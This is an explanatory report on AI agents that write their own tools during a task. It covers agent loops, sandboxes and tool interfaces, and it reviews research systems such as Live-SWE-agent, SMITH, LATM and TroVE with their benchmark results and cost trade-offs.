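# AI agents that write their own tools during a task, and how reliable those tools are

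## What is a tool that an agent builds for itself?

A self-built tool is a small program that an AI agent writes partway through a job to help finish it. For example, if a user asks for totals from a folder of untidy spreadsheets, the agent might write a function that cleans a spreadsheet and then run it on every file, instead of reading the files one at a time. The user usually sees only the totals, but their accuracy depends on code that the user did not ask for and may never open.

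Agents now routinely build their own tools. *CUAWright* (2026) tested an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, and gave it a workspace for its own files. The agent saved at least one file of code in 89 tasks, or 84.8% of the total. In one of these tasks, the user wanted information about medical visits in 2024 from the files on a desktop. The agent wrote a program that combined all the image files into one picture, then got the information it needed from that picture rather than opening each image to see whether it was medical.

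### How a language model comes to run code

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file on its own, and if asked to add up a long column of figures, it can only write a plausible total. Developers therefore surround the model with ordinary software, called the scaffold, which carries out some of what the model writes and returns the result. An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it stops.

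*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. If the model responds with a request to run a tool, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model responds with a message to the user instead. One job can take hundreds of tool calls. When the accumulated record gets too long for the model to take in, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so late in a long job the model may be working from a condensed account of its earlier work.

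The same loop has a compact formal version. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write the agent's choice at step $t$ as

$$a_t \in (\mathcal{D} \times \mathcal{U}) \cup \{\text{Finish}(y)\}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the inventory of tools, $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of arguments a tool can take, and $\text{Finish}(y)$ means stopping with the answer $y$. Every tool call returns some feedback and may change the environment (a file now exists that did not before), and the model picks its next action in light of the whole history.

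Most tools in the inventory do one thing, such as searching the web, but code execution takes a program as its argument, and the agent can write any program. Developers usually run these programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad command cannot damage anything outside. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a typical sandbox for the company's Claude models, a Linux container with one processor, 5 GiB of memory and no internet access. It has Python and common libraries such as pandas, which handles tables. After each command, the model receives the program's printed output, any error messages, and a return code, where 0 means success and any other number means failure. Claude uses the sandbox for tasks such as parsing files and long calculations, and answers simple arithmetic directly.

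A sandbox protects the machine but does not make the answer more likely to be correct. It also may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that Codex sandboxes only its own command-line tool, and that tools from outside providers have to supply their own safeguards.

### Forty sales exports

The rest of this report uses one example. A user uploads 40 monthly sales exports and asks for net revenue (sales minus refunds) by region. The company changed its sales software more than once in that time, so some files are Excel workbooks and others are plain text, and the column names differ.

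The first pass round the loop might go like this. The model reads the request and writes a short command that lists the files and prints the top rows of a few. The scaffold runs the command in the sandbox. The output shows that some files have a column headed "Region" and others have "Territory", and that some of the text files separate their columns with semicolons. That output goes into the prompt, and the model now has enough to choose its next step, which is to write a function:

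```python
from pathlib import Path
import pandas as pd

def load_export(path):
    """Read one monthly export. Returns region and amount,
    with refunds as negative amounts."""
    if path.suffix == ".xlsx":
        df = pd.read_excel(path)
    else:
        df = pd.read_csv(path, sep=None, engine="python")
    df = df.rename(columns=str.lower)
    df = df.rename(columns={"territory": "region"})
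    df["region"] = df["region"].str.strip().str.title()
    df["amount"] = pd.to_numeric(df["amount"], errors="coerce")
    return df[["region", "amount"]]

sales = pd.concat([load_export(p) for p in Path("exports").iterdir()])
net = sales.groupby("region")["amount"].sum()
```

The function opens one file in whichever format it finds, gives the columns standard names, makes the spelling of the regions consistent and converts the amounts to numbers. A later section covers a defect in the number conversion. The second-to-last line calls `load_export()` 40 times and stacks the results into one table. The last line adds up the amounts for each region.

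Everything after that depends on the function. The regional totals, any chart comparing the regions, and the final message's statement about which region brought in the most all come from the stacked table, and none of these steps goes back to the original files. The model receives only what the program prints, which here might be a handful of totals, while the code processes many thousands of rows inside the sandbox.

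### Supplied tools, scripts, self-built tools and libraries

People use "tool" for several things that differ in who wrote them and how long they last. The sales job could involve all of them.

| | Who writes it, and when | How long it lasts | In the sales job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied tool | A developer, before the job starts | Until the developer changes or withdraws it | The code-execution tool |
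| Throwaway script | The agent, during the job | One run | The command that prints the top rows |
| Self-built tool | The agent, during the job | The rest of the job | `load_export()` |
| Library tool | Usually an agent, during earlier work | Later jobs as well | `load_export()`, saved for next month's export |

In practice, it can be hard to tell a throwaway script from a self-built tool. *CUAWright* counted 776 code files in its OSWorld 2 runs, of which 192, or 24.7%, appeared in at least two separate commands. By that count, about three quarters of the files GPT-5.6 Sol saved were closer to throwaway scripts. But the count can err in both directions. A file that loops over 40 exports in a single command counts as used once, as the code above would. A script that the agent runs, corrects and runs again counts as reused, even though it did only one piece of work. The figure therefore mainly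 suggests that both kinds of code are common.

A self-built tool differs from a library tool in that it is not kept after the task. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) makes this distinction among research systems. CREATOR and Live-SWE-agent write tools for the current task and do not keep them, whereas Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves its programs and uses them again later. Tools are often discarded by default. In Anthropic's sandbox, each request starts in a fresh container unless the developer asks for the earlier one back, and a container expires 30 days after its creation. Unless someone saves a tool such as `load_export()`, it disappears, and an agent that needs it next month has to write another.

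Keeping a tool also makes any mistake in it more serious, because the mistake can affect jobs that the tool's author never saw. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, argues that new tools need validation and documentation before they join an agent's collection, and that otherwise a growing collection can make the agent more brittle. Systems that keep a library of tools do tend to check each one before adding it. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) compares several such systems. One admits a tool only if the full solution containing it runs correctly and wins a three-way selection. Another checks that the code runs and produces the right answer, first for the specific problem and then again after the system has rewritten the solution as a general tool. This second method requires problems whose answers are already known,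 and the user with 40 sales exports doesn't have a known answer to check against.

### The interface

To call a tool, an agent has to know what it is for and what to give it. The statement of these things is the tool's interface, or schema. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a benchmark of tool creation, defines it as a triple

$$t = \langle \eta, \phi, \delta \rangle$$

in which $\eta$ is a unique name for calling the tool, $\phi$ is a typed list of its parameters with any constraints on them, and $\delta$ is a description in plain language of what the tool does and when to use it. For the sales function, $\eta$ is `load_export`, $\phi$ is a single file path, and $\delta$ is the text in quotation marks under the function's name. A caller relies on the interface and can ignore the code behind it. That is the whole convenience of a tool, and it also means that if the description promises negative amounts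 for refunds, the later steps will go ahead as though the amounts were negative.

Supplied tools increasingly share one interface format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024, and *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) reports that it has since become the standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C, the plug that fits many devices. When a new version came out in July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

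Under MCP, the program that offers tools is a server. The agent's software sends it the message `tools/list` and gets back the name, description and input schema of each tool. To use one, it sends `tools/call` with a name and some arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of `get_weather`, which requires one piece of text, a city name or zip code, and returns the current conditions there. Written the same way, the interface of the sales function would be:

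```json
{
  "name": "load_export",
  "description": "Read one monthly export. Returns region and
                  amount, with refunds as negative amounts.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

(The description runs over two lines here only to fit the page.)

In the Model Context Protocol, a developer can give a tool an output schema, which fixes the form of its results. The server must then return results that conform to the schema, and the specification recommends that the receiving software check them. This check catches a tool that returns text where the schema calls for a number, but not one that returns the wrong number. The protocol also lets tools report errors. If a tool rejects a departure date because it is in the past, it sends back a message that explains the problem, and the model can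 try again with a better date. This works only if the tool includes a check that detects the problem.

Self-built tools vary a lot in how much of this apparatus they have. In *SEARL* (2026), a system that trains agents to build up a store of tools, the agent creates a tool by calling another tool, and has to supply a name, a description, the arguments, the return value and the code. The system runs each new tool immediately and filters out those whose creation failed. *LACUNA* (2026) has no separate schemas. A tool is just a function that the agent's code can reach, and the compiler checks every call against the function's declared types. `load_export()` has neither protection, because it isn't registered anywhere and Python does not check types before a call runs.

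`load_export()` is part of an argument to the code-execution tool, so it never enters the inventory $\mathcal{D}$ in the notation of Xu and colleagues. This matters because schema checks are one of the main ways developers control agents. In the loop that Xu (2026) describes in *AI Agent Systems*, the scaffold validates each proposed action against the tool's schema before carrying it out. But the schema of Codex's command-line tool, as Bolin shows it, has only one required field, the command to run, so a command that calls a faulty function still passes the check.

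### Capability, reliability and the missing specification

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it does it, and how limited the harm is when it fails. An agent that gets the regional totals right in seven runs out of ten has the capability, but a finance department would still have to check its figures before sending them out. Xu lists capability versus reliability among the trade-offs that agent designers face, along with speed versus accuracy.

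Self-built tools don't quite fit this distinction. Once written, `load_export()` always returns the same table for the same file. But if the user ran the job again from the start, the agent might write a different function that treated refunds differently and produced different totals. Within one run, all 40 calls share any mistakes in the function, so similar-looking results from month to month are weak evidence that any of them is right.

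A developer decides what a supplied tool should do and has the chance to test it before anyone depends on it. Anthropic advises developers to evaluate such tools by giving them to an agent along with many test tasks, one at a time. Nobody specified, reviewed or tested `load_export()` before its output went into the answer, except that the agent may well have tried it on a file or two. In that case, the only check came from the agent that wrote the code.

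The lack of a specification is arguably the deepest of these problems, because without one even a careful reviewer would have little to check the code against. The user asked for net revenue by region but did not say which region should get a sale whose territory is blank, whether a cancelled order counts as a refund, or what to do if the same month appears in two files. The agent has to decide each of these when it writes the function. *Tool-Genesis* builds its benchmark around this situation. The model gets a plain-language description of the task, with no interface, and has to work out what the tools should be and how to make them run.

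## How does an agent build a tool in the middle of a task, and does it help?

Researchers had language models write their own tools before those models could run long jobs as agents. *CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023) has an early version of ChatGPT solve maths problems in four stages. The model first writes a general function that doesn't depend on the particular numbers in the question, then writes the code that calls the function for this question. A Python interpreter runs everything, and if the code crashes, the model gets the error message and tries to repair it. In one example, the problem reduces to three equations in three unknowns. The model writes a solver for any system of that kind, then separate code that calls the solver and adds up the results, since the question asks for a sum.

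This method worked somewhat better than writing a one-off program. It solved 59.7% of the competition problems in MATH, compared with 53.9% for a model that wrote a new program for each problem and had the same chance to repair crashes. When the model wrote the function and the call together, it solved 57.2%, so a little over half of the gain came simply from writing a general function. The gain was similar on TabMWP, which asks questions about tables (94.7% against 87.3%). It was only 1.8 points on a set of about 2,000 unusual problems that Qian and colleagues assembled to show the need for new tools (63.8% against 62.0%). Hints about the purpose, inputs and outputs of the right tool raised the method's score on that set to 75.7%, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in deciding what to build.

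In CREATOR, the model writes its tool before it has tried anything. This suits a maths problem, where the question contains all the information the model needs, better than it suits the 40 sales exports, where the model has to open the files to find out that some have a "Territory" column.

### Live-SWE-agent, step by step

*LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can build tools at any point in a task. Live-SWE-agent receives a software project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and has to fix the bug or add the feature. It is built on mini-SWE-agent, an existing agent of about 100 lines of code whose only tool is bash, the standard command language of Linux. Xia and colleagues kept mini-SWE-agent's loop and changed only the text that the model receives.

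The opening instructions now tell the model that it can write its own tools in Python, that each should print informative output or error messages, and that a tool can be as narrow as the current task requires. They also tell it to write at least a simple tool for editing files, so the model writes edit tools in Live-SWE-agent's runs partly because it is told to.

The other change is a short reflection message that the scaffold sends with the output of every command. It prompts the model to review its steps so far and decide whether a new tool would help, and includes a note that a tool can be worth having even where basic bash commands would do. In the sales job, this message would arrive just after the model had seen the mismatched column names, about when a function like `load_export()` starts to look worthwhile.

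The model makes a tool by writing a bash command that saves a script to a file, then runs the script with arguments like any other program. The tool has no schema, and the scaffold does not check it before the model relies on it.

The edit tool shows what an agent can gain over plain bash. The usual bash command for replacing text in a file is `sed`. If a model runs `sed -i 's/Territory/Region/' load.py` and the file does not contain "Territory", `sed` changes nothing, prints nothing and still returns a success code, so the model may carry on as though it had fixed the file. The edit tool that Xia and colleagues show can replace, insert or delete text, and it prints a warning if it cannot find the text to replace. The model then learns about the failure at the next step and can try again.

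Another of the agent's tools searches code. It skips irrelevant folders, shows the lines around each match and stops after 20 matches, so that a broad search does not fill the model's context. A single bash command can do roughly the same, but it needs a long string of options. Without the custom tool, the agent often took several steps to do a basic search.

Some tools fit only one job. The software behind Open Library, a catalogue of books, reads MARC records, a format that libraries use for publication data. The files can be binary, so a person or a model cannot just print one and read it. While working on Open Library's code, the agent wrote an analyser that opens a MARC file and prints the language-related fields in readable form. The analyser parses the record with Open Library's own code, so it shows what the project currently does with a file, which helps with debugging. But if the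 project misreads a field, the analyser will show the same misreading.

Xia and colleagues give three reasons not to build all the tools at the start: the need for a tool like the MARC analyser becomes clear only once the work is under way, agents often revise their tools as they go, and a large set of ready-made tools can mislead a model.

### What the scores show

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from Python projects, with automated tests that check whether a fix works. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, mini-SWE-agent solved 70.6% of them at an average cost of 56 cents per problem, and Live-SWE-agent solved 75.4% at 68 cents. Xia and colleagues also ran comparisons on 50 of these problems, chosen at random. The table gives the percentage each agent solved, with mini-SWE-agent first.

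| Model | All 500 problems | 50 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | – | 44 → 14 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8 → 63.0 | 60 → 58 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0 → 68.4 | 60 → 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6 → 75.4 | 62 → 76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 → 77.4 | – |

An ablation, which removes parts of a system to see which ones matter, also used the smaller set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% of the 50 problems without tool-building, 64% with the opening instructions alone, and 76% with the reflection message as well. Most of the gain appears to come from reflection, though it raised the average number of tools per problem only from 2.92 with the instructions alone to 3.28.

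If the number of tools hardly changed, something else must explain the jump. Xia and colleagues think the reminder leads the agent to build tools that suit the particular problem better. Stopping to review the work may also help in itself, whether or not the agent then builds a tool. The ablation did not include a reflection message that left out any mention of tools, which would help to separate these explanations.

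Much of the jump could also be luck. Each of the 50 problems counts for two percentage points, so the three scores correspond to 31, 32 and 38 solved problems, and the instructions alone added only one. If we treat the first and last scores as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point difference runs from about −4 to +32 points. Both versions faced the same problems, so a more precise comparison is possible, but it requires knowing which results changed. If the full version solved seven new problems and still solved all the old ones, a split that lopsided would occur about 2% of the time if tool-building made no difference. If it solved ten new ones and lost three, the probability would be about 9%, which is much weaker evidence. Each score also comes from one attempt per problem, and the same agent can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

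GPT-5-Mini shows how noisy the small set is. It lost two points on the 50 problems and gained 3.2 on the full 500.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain is smaller in the larger run mainly because the baseline, mini-SWE-agent, scored 70.6% on the full set but only 62% on the 50-problem set, where it happened to do unusually badly. Live-SWE-agent, which builds its own tools, scored almost the same on both, 75.4% and 76%. If the small comparison used the same runs as the large one, the gain on the other 450 problems is only 3.8 points.

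The result on 500 problems is much better evidence, and the gain is probably real. A net gain of 24 problems is statistically significant by the usual test unless more than about 150 problems changed result in either direction. All four models improved, by 3.2 to 4.8 points. However, Xia and colleagues reused published scores for mini-SWE-agent where they could, so the two agents may have run under slightly different conditions.

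GPT-5-Nano's fall from 44% to 14% is too large for chance to explain, even with 50 problems. The model often got stuck in a loop, and Xia and colleagues concluded from its runs that it did not understand what the custom tools were for. They also suggest that the benefit grows as models get stronger. The scores on the full set don't really support this, since Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model there, gained exactly as much as GPT-5-Mini, the weakest.

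On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems in four programming languages, Live-SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.8%. SWE-agent, which comes with hand-written tools for viewing and editing files, solved 43.6% with the same model. That gap of 16 problems could easily be due to chance. Even a tie would be interesting, though, because SWE-agent has close to 7,000 lines of code and Live-SWE-agent is a very small agent with a longer prompt.

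### The same benchmarks a year later

Both benchmarks have become less trusted since then. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports that the top score on that benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had audited 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions.

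Fixes that pass SWE-bench may also fall short of what a project's maintainers would accept. The evaluation organisation METR brought in maintainers for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) and found that many passing fixes would not satisfy them. METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, since more feedback might help, but it warns that a naive reading of the scores can overestimate how useful agents are.

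OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are faulty too. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of 100 random problems, found that the most common fault was tests that were too lenient. In one problem, users of a forum program should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so an agent could pass without making the change.

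Scores on SWE-Bench Pro have risen well past Live-SWE-agent's 45.8%. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* (2026) lists a top score of 61.5% among models that Scale AI tested with the same scaffolding, and a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, reported by its vendor.

Live-SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent faced the same tests, so faulty tests do not explain why Live-SWE-agent did better. Its lead shows that agents with 2025 models passed more of these tests when they built tools, but a fix that passes may still be poor. The lead also does not directly measure whether the tools themselves were correct, which needs separate tests.

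### Training one model to build and use tools

GPT-5-Nano's result suggests that some models lack the skill to build useful tools. SMITH, the system in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (August 2026), tries to teach this skill through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes it more likely to repeat what earned more reward.

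SMITH trains a single model on two kinds of task. In a build task, the model is given four questions of one type with their answers, and writes a Python function and a schema for it. In a use task, it has to answer a new question by calling a tool. It gets the tool's schema but not its code, along with the schemas of two unrelated tools, so it has to pick the right one. Since the tools come from its own earlier build tasks, a vague schema lowers the model's reward later.

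Most of the reward for building depends on 16 further questions that the model did not see while writing the tool. An evaluator, which is a recent copy of the model, tries to answer them with the tool:

$$r_{\text{build}} = r_{\text{format}} + \frac{k}{16}$$

Here $k$ is the number of questions that the evaluator answers correctly through a successful call to the tool. The term $r_{\text{format}}$ is 0.5 if the response has one function and one schema that agree on names and parameters, and 0 otherwise. Correct answers reached without the tool do not count, because otherwise the model could earn the reward with a useless tool. The 16 questions are harder than the four examples, so a function that fits only the easy cases scores badly.

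A larger language model grades the code and the schema, and this grade is a separate reward. The grade is halved if the code and schema disagree, and code with a syntax error gets −0.5. In a use task, a correct answer earns more if it takes fewer turns. By the paper's formula, the reward is 1.76 after one turn and 0.6 after five.

The training tasks were 13 types of puzzle with exact answers, such as converting numbers between bases or solving the Tower of Hanoi. On ten new types of puzzle, the trained model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, scored 79.9%. The training clearly helped, since the same model without it scored 58.3% using a similarly simple way of making tools. An untrained model with 30 billion parameters scored 74.1%. The trained model had a smaller lead over CRAFT, a more elaborate tool-making scaffold, which scored 76.5% with the untrained 4-billion-parameter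 model. On the game puzzles, CRAFT beat SMITH by 89.5% to 63.7%.

SMITH's developers credit the gain to training both skills in one model, but their ablations only partly support this. A builder paired with a separately trained user scored 58.9% on the new puzzles, against 78.3% for the full system in the same comparison. But a model trained only to build tools scored 68.8%, slightly higher than the 66.9% for a model that learned both skills with a fixed evaluator. Joint training therefore seems to help only in combination with the other parts of the system, including an evaluator that improves along with the model.

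The tools carried over to other models. With tools from the trained model, a tiny model of 350 million parameters improved from 11.6% to 42.9% on the new puzzles, slightly above the 41.5% it reached with tools from the untrained 30-billion-parameter model.

The largest model trained in the SMITH paper has 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind leading agents. The paper leaves open whether the gains would hold for larger models. The method also needs a few solved examples for each tool, which the sales job lacks.

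### Building tools for science questions

Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Tools*, built a system that needs no training. Their method, Test-Time Tool Evolution, can start with an empty library, and it breaks each science question into steps. For each step, it compares a description of what the step requires with the descriptions of the tools in the library $L$, and chooses a tool $T^*$:

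$$T^* = \begin{cases} \text{the most similar tool in } L & \text{if its similarity is at least } \tau \\ \text{a newly written tool} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ sets how close a match has to be. A new tool has to pass a syntax check, a test run and a check that it makes sense for the scientific field. If it fails, the system falls back on ordinary reasoning or a one-off program. If it passes, the system splits it into smaller functions and keeps those that are not too similar to anything already in the library. This similarity check could mistake a corrected version of a faulty function for a duplicate, and the system would then keep the faulty one.

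On SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, the method got 45% right, compared with 31% for one-off programs and 37% for the best rival tool-making system. On SciEval, it got 30%, compared with 21% for one-off programs and 24% for the best rival. It also led on a third benchmark, SciEvo, with 62% against the best rival's 56%. That result deserves less weight because Lu and colleagues used their own method to build SciEvo's tool library.

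All of these scores come from GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023. The method also gives the model a lot of extra help, including a plan for each question. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 36.4% when the library was searched step by step instead of with the whole question, so some of the advantage over one-off programs comes from the planning.

*Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* separates tool-building further from the main task. When the agent needs a tool that doesn't exist, it files a "build ticket" describing the problem. A separate loop then writes the tool and a test script, runs the test in a sandbox and sends the result to a second model for review. It repeats this until the tool passes both the test and the review. The agent receives only the finished tool, so the long record of failed versions doesn't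 crowd its context.

### Saved tools or fresh code?

Bash already lets an agent run any program, so whether it helps an agent to write code is a separate question from whether it helps to package that code as a tool. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested both in September 2026 with newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The agents were given 174 tasks in a simulated software company, TheAgentCompany, and 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law from the APEX-Agents benchmark. Some agents had only a fixed set of supplied tools, and others had only bash. Others had bash, a folder that persisted from task to task, and instructions that encouraged them to build reusable tools and keep them there.

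Writing code helped a lot. Agents with bash alone scored 24.6 points higher than agents with only the supplied tools on TheAgentCompany, and 6.2 points higher on APEX-Agents. Building tools on top of that made no detectable difference:

| | Bash alone, compared with supplied tools | Bash and self-built tools, compared with bash alone |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | +24.6 (20.6 to 29.0) | −1.6 (−3.6 to +0.3) |
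| APEX-Agents | +6.2 (3.6 to 8.7) | −0.2 (−2.4 to +2.0) |

The figures are differences in average score, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Both intervals in the right-hand column are entirely below the 4.8-point gain that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got from Live-SWE-agent. The agents called a self-built tool in about 60% of the runs, and even in those runs the average difference was −0.6 points on TheAgentCompany and +0.1 on APEX-Agents.

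The agents with only bash also wrote a lot of code. On APEX-Agents, their typical command was 12 lines long, and about two thirds of their commands contained a loop or a condition. Agents that built tools wrote shorter commands, typically five lines, because some of their code was in saved files. Mak and colleagues were therefore comparing saved code with newly written code, and for these models newly written code worked just as well.

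The two experiments differ in several ways, so this does not refute the Live-SWE-agent result. Mak and colleagues used office tasks as well as coding, and their instructions encouraged tools that would be useful in later tasks. Xia and colleagues told the agent that a tool need not be general. The models are also most of a year apart. A stronger model may make fewer of the mistakes that a custom edit tool catches, so the tool would help it less. That would fit both results, but neither experiment tests it.

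Tools that make editing easier can also lead agents to make more repeated edits. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) tested four models with either a full set of ready-made tools or bash alone. With the ready-made tools, all four returned more often to patch files they had already edited. The largest, Nemotron-3 550B, did so 4.6 times per task, compared with 1.5 times with bash alone. Each edit was simpler, but the models often needed more rounds of small repairs to finish the same change. The study supplied these tools, but an edit tool that an agent writes for itself could well have the same effect.

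*CUAWright* (October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on OSWorld 2 when its instructions forbade it to create or change files from the command line. Its average score fell from 67.9% to 55.5%, and the share of tasks it fully completed fell from 27.6% to 15.5%. The rule stopped the agent from saving scripts to use as tools, but it also stopped the agent from editing the user's documents with code, so it had to make every change through the applications' menus and windows. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the drop came from the missing tools.

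## Do agents reuse the tools they keep?

On Mak and colleagues' office tasks, agents that kept their tools scored no higher than agents that wrote new code each time. Keeping tools could still save work, since an agent can write a tool once and call it many times. But this only helps if later tasks need the tool and the agent finds and uses it.

### The economic case

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed that an expensive model should write tools for a cheap model to use. In its system, LATM, GPT-4 receives three solved examples of one type of question and writes a Python function that should handle any question of that type. If the function crashes, GPT-4 reads the error message and tries again. It then turns three more solved examples into unit tests. When a test fails, GPT-4 may correct only how the test calls the function, so this step can reject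 a bad tool but can't repair it. A function that passes goes to GPT-3.5 Turbo, along with examples of how to turn a question into a function call.

One type of question asks for a meeting time that suits everyone. The function GPT-4 wrote finds the overlap between lists of free times, so GPT-3.5 only has to extract the times from the question and pass them to it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each type of question.

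| Type of question | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's tool | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a meeting | 18.9 | 100 | 55.6 |
| Closing open brackets | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Logical deduction | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 |
| Chinese remainder problems | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The models without tools reasoned in text and did not run code. The table therefore shows that code helps a lot on questions like these, but it doesn't show that a saved function does better than a newly written one.

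To handle mixed requests, LATM adds a dispatcher, a cheap model that compares each request with the stored tools. If a tool fits, the dispatcher passes the request to the tool user. If none does, a strong model or a person answers it, and the system stores the request until it has enough similar ones to build a tool from. As the dispatcher, GPT-3.5 picked the right tool 95% of the time on a mixture of the six types, and in a separate test it correctly judged whether a request needed a new tool 96% of the time. But types as different as sorting words and scheduling meetings are fairly easy to tell apart, and choosing from a library of hundreds of similar functions would be harder.

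The cost argument comes down to a short formula. *AgentEvolver* (2026) gives the net saving after $n$ uses as

$$\Delta C(n) = n(c_0 - c_1) - C_{\text{dev}}$$

where $C_{\text{dev}}$ is the cost of developing and testing the tool, $c_0$ is the cost of doing the job once without it, and $c_1$ is the cost of doing the job once with it. The tool breaks even when this reaches zero, at

$$n^* = \frac{C_{\text{dev}}}{c_0 - c_1}$$

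In an illustrative calculation, a tool built with LATM pays for itself on the seventh request. In 2023, a GPT-4 call cost over 15 times as much as a GPT-3.5 call, so let a GPT-3.5 call cost 1 unit and a GPT-4 call 15. Suppose that all calls are the same length and that building a tool takes six GPT-4 calls, or 90 units. A request then costs 15 units if GPT-4 answers it directly, or 2 units if GPT-3.5 acts as both dispatcher and tool user. The tool saves 13 units per request, so it recovers the 90 units after about 6.9 requests. Cai and colleagues tested each tool on 240 questions, which at these prices would cost 570 units with the tool, including building it, and 3,600 without it.

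All of this saving comes from replacing GPT-4 with a cheaper model. If GPT-4 used the tools itself, every request would still need a GPT-4 call.

The sales job has no such advantage if the same model does everything. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that a tested and documented `load_export()` costs $2.00 more to write than a quick version. Writing a new quick version each month costs 50 cents, while finding and calling the saved tool costs 10 cents. The saved tool breaks even after five more exports, or ten if the agent also spends 20 cents each month checking that it still fits the new file. If the company changes its sales software again before then, the tool never pays for itself.

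*ReproBridge* (2026) has agents turn the code behind machine-learning papers into packages that are easier to rerun. Building packages for 36 papers cost $5,026. With Anthropic's Sonnet 5, one round of work on all 36 papers cost $1,317 using the packages, compared with $1,726 using the original code. At a saving of $409 a round, it takes 13 rounds to recover the cost of building the packages.

Failed builds can greatly increase the number of uses a tool needs to break even. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a system that writes reusable skills for embodied agents, which act through a physical or simulated body. A typical successful build cost $6.69, but many builds failed, and the failures often cost more than the successes. The whole program cost $55 per finished skill, about eight times the cost of a typical successful build. At that ratio, the sales tool would need about 40 exports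 to break even instead of five.

In *EvoClawBench* (2026), agents write their own skills and then reuse them. On the subset of tasks used for the cost analysis, the skills never recovered the cost of writing them, because a run with a saved skill cost at least as much as a run without one. They saved time overall only after 9 to 14 reuses.

An agent has to decide whether to build a tool before it knows how often the task will come up again. *AllocBench* (2026) tests this decision by giving the agent a series of tasks from a hidden distribution and limiting how many tools it can create.

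### TroVE's three modes

In LATM's main experiment, the questions are already sorted by type, so every tool is sure to be useful again. *TroVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024) studies the harder case, in which questions arrive one after another without known answers and the system has to work out which functions are worth keeping.

TroVE starts with an empty toolbox. For each question, the model writes 15 programs, five in each of three modes:

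- **Create:** the model writes a new function and uses it to answer the question.
- **Import:** the model uses functions that are already in the toolbox.
- **Skip:** the model ignores the toolbox and writes an ordinary program.

TroVE runs all 15 programs, discards those that crash, and takes the most common answer. Ties go to the program with the fewest operations. If the winning program contains a new function, TroVE adds that function to the toolbox. The majority vote replaces an answer key, which is useful for jobs like the sales exports, but several programs can make the same mistake and agree on a wrong answer.

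Every 200 questions, TroVE removes functions used fewer than $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10} n$ times, where $n$ is the number of questions so far. The threshold is 1.15 after 200 questions and 1.5 after 1,000, so in practice TroVE keeps functions used at least twice.

Wang and colleagues reported that TroVE, using CodeLlama-7B, a small open model from 2023, did better than a plain baseline on every dataset they tried. On the MATH competition problems, accuracy rose from 12% to 20%. TroVE's toolboxes were also small, with 10 functions for the table questions in TabMWP, compared with 3,175 from a method that wrote functions separately for each question. People checking TroVE's solutions were 31% faster and 13% more accurate than people checking the baselines' solutions, which could help users even if the answers were no better.

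TroVE's correct solutions on MATH rarely reused a function from its library, although its gain there had seemed to show that a library helps. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) reran TroVE on MATH and found only 15 functions in the toolboxes for seven subjects. Four subjects had nothing in their toolboxes except lines that import standard Python packages. Correct solutions reused a function three times in 3,201 questions (`is_prime` twice and `is_perfect_square` once), and a model can write either function in a few lines.

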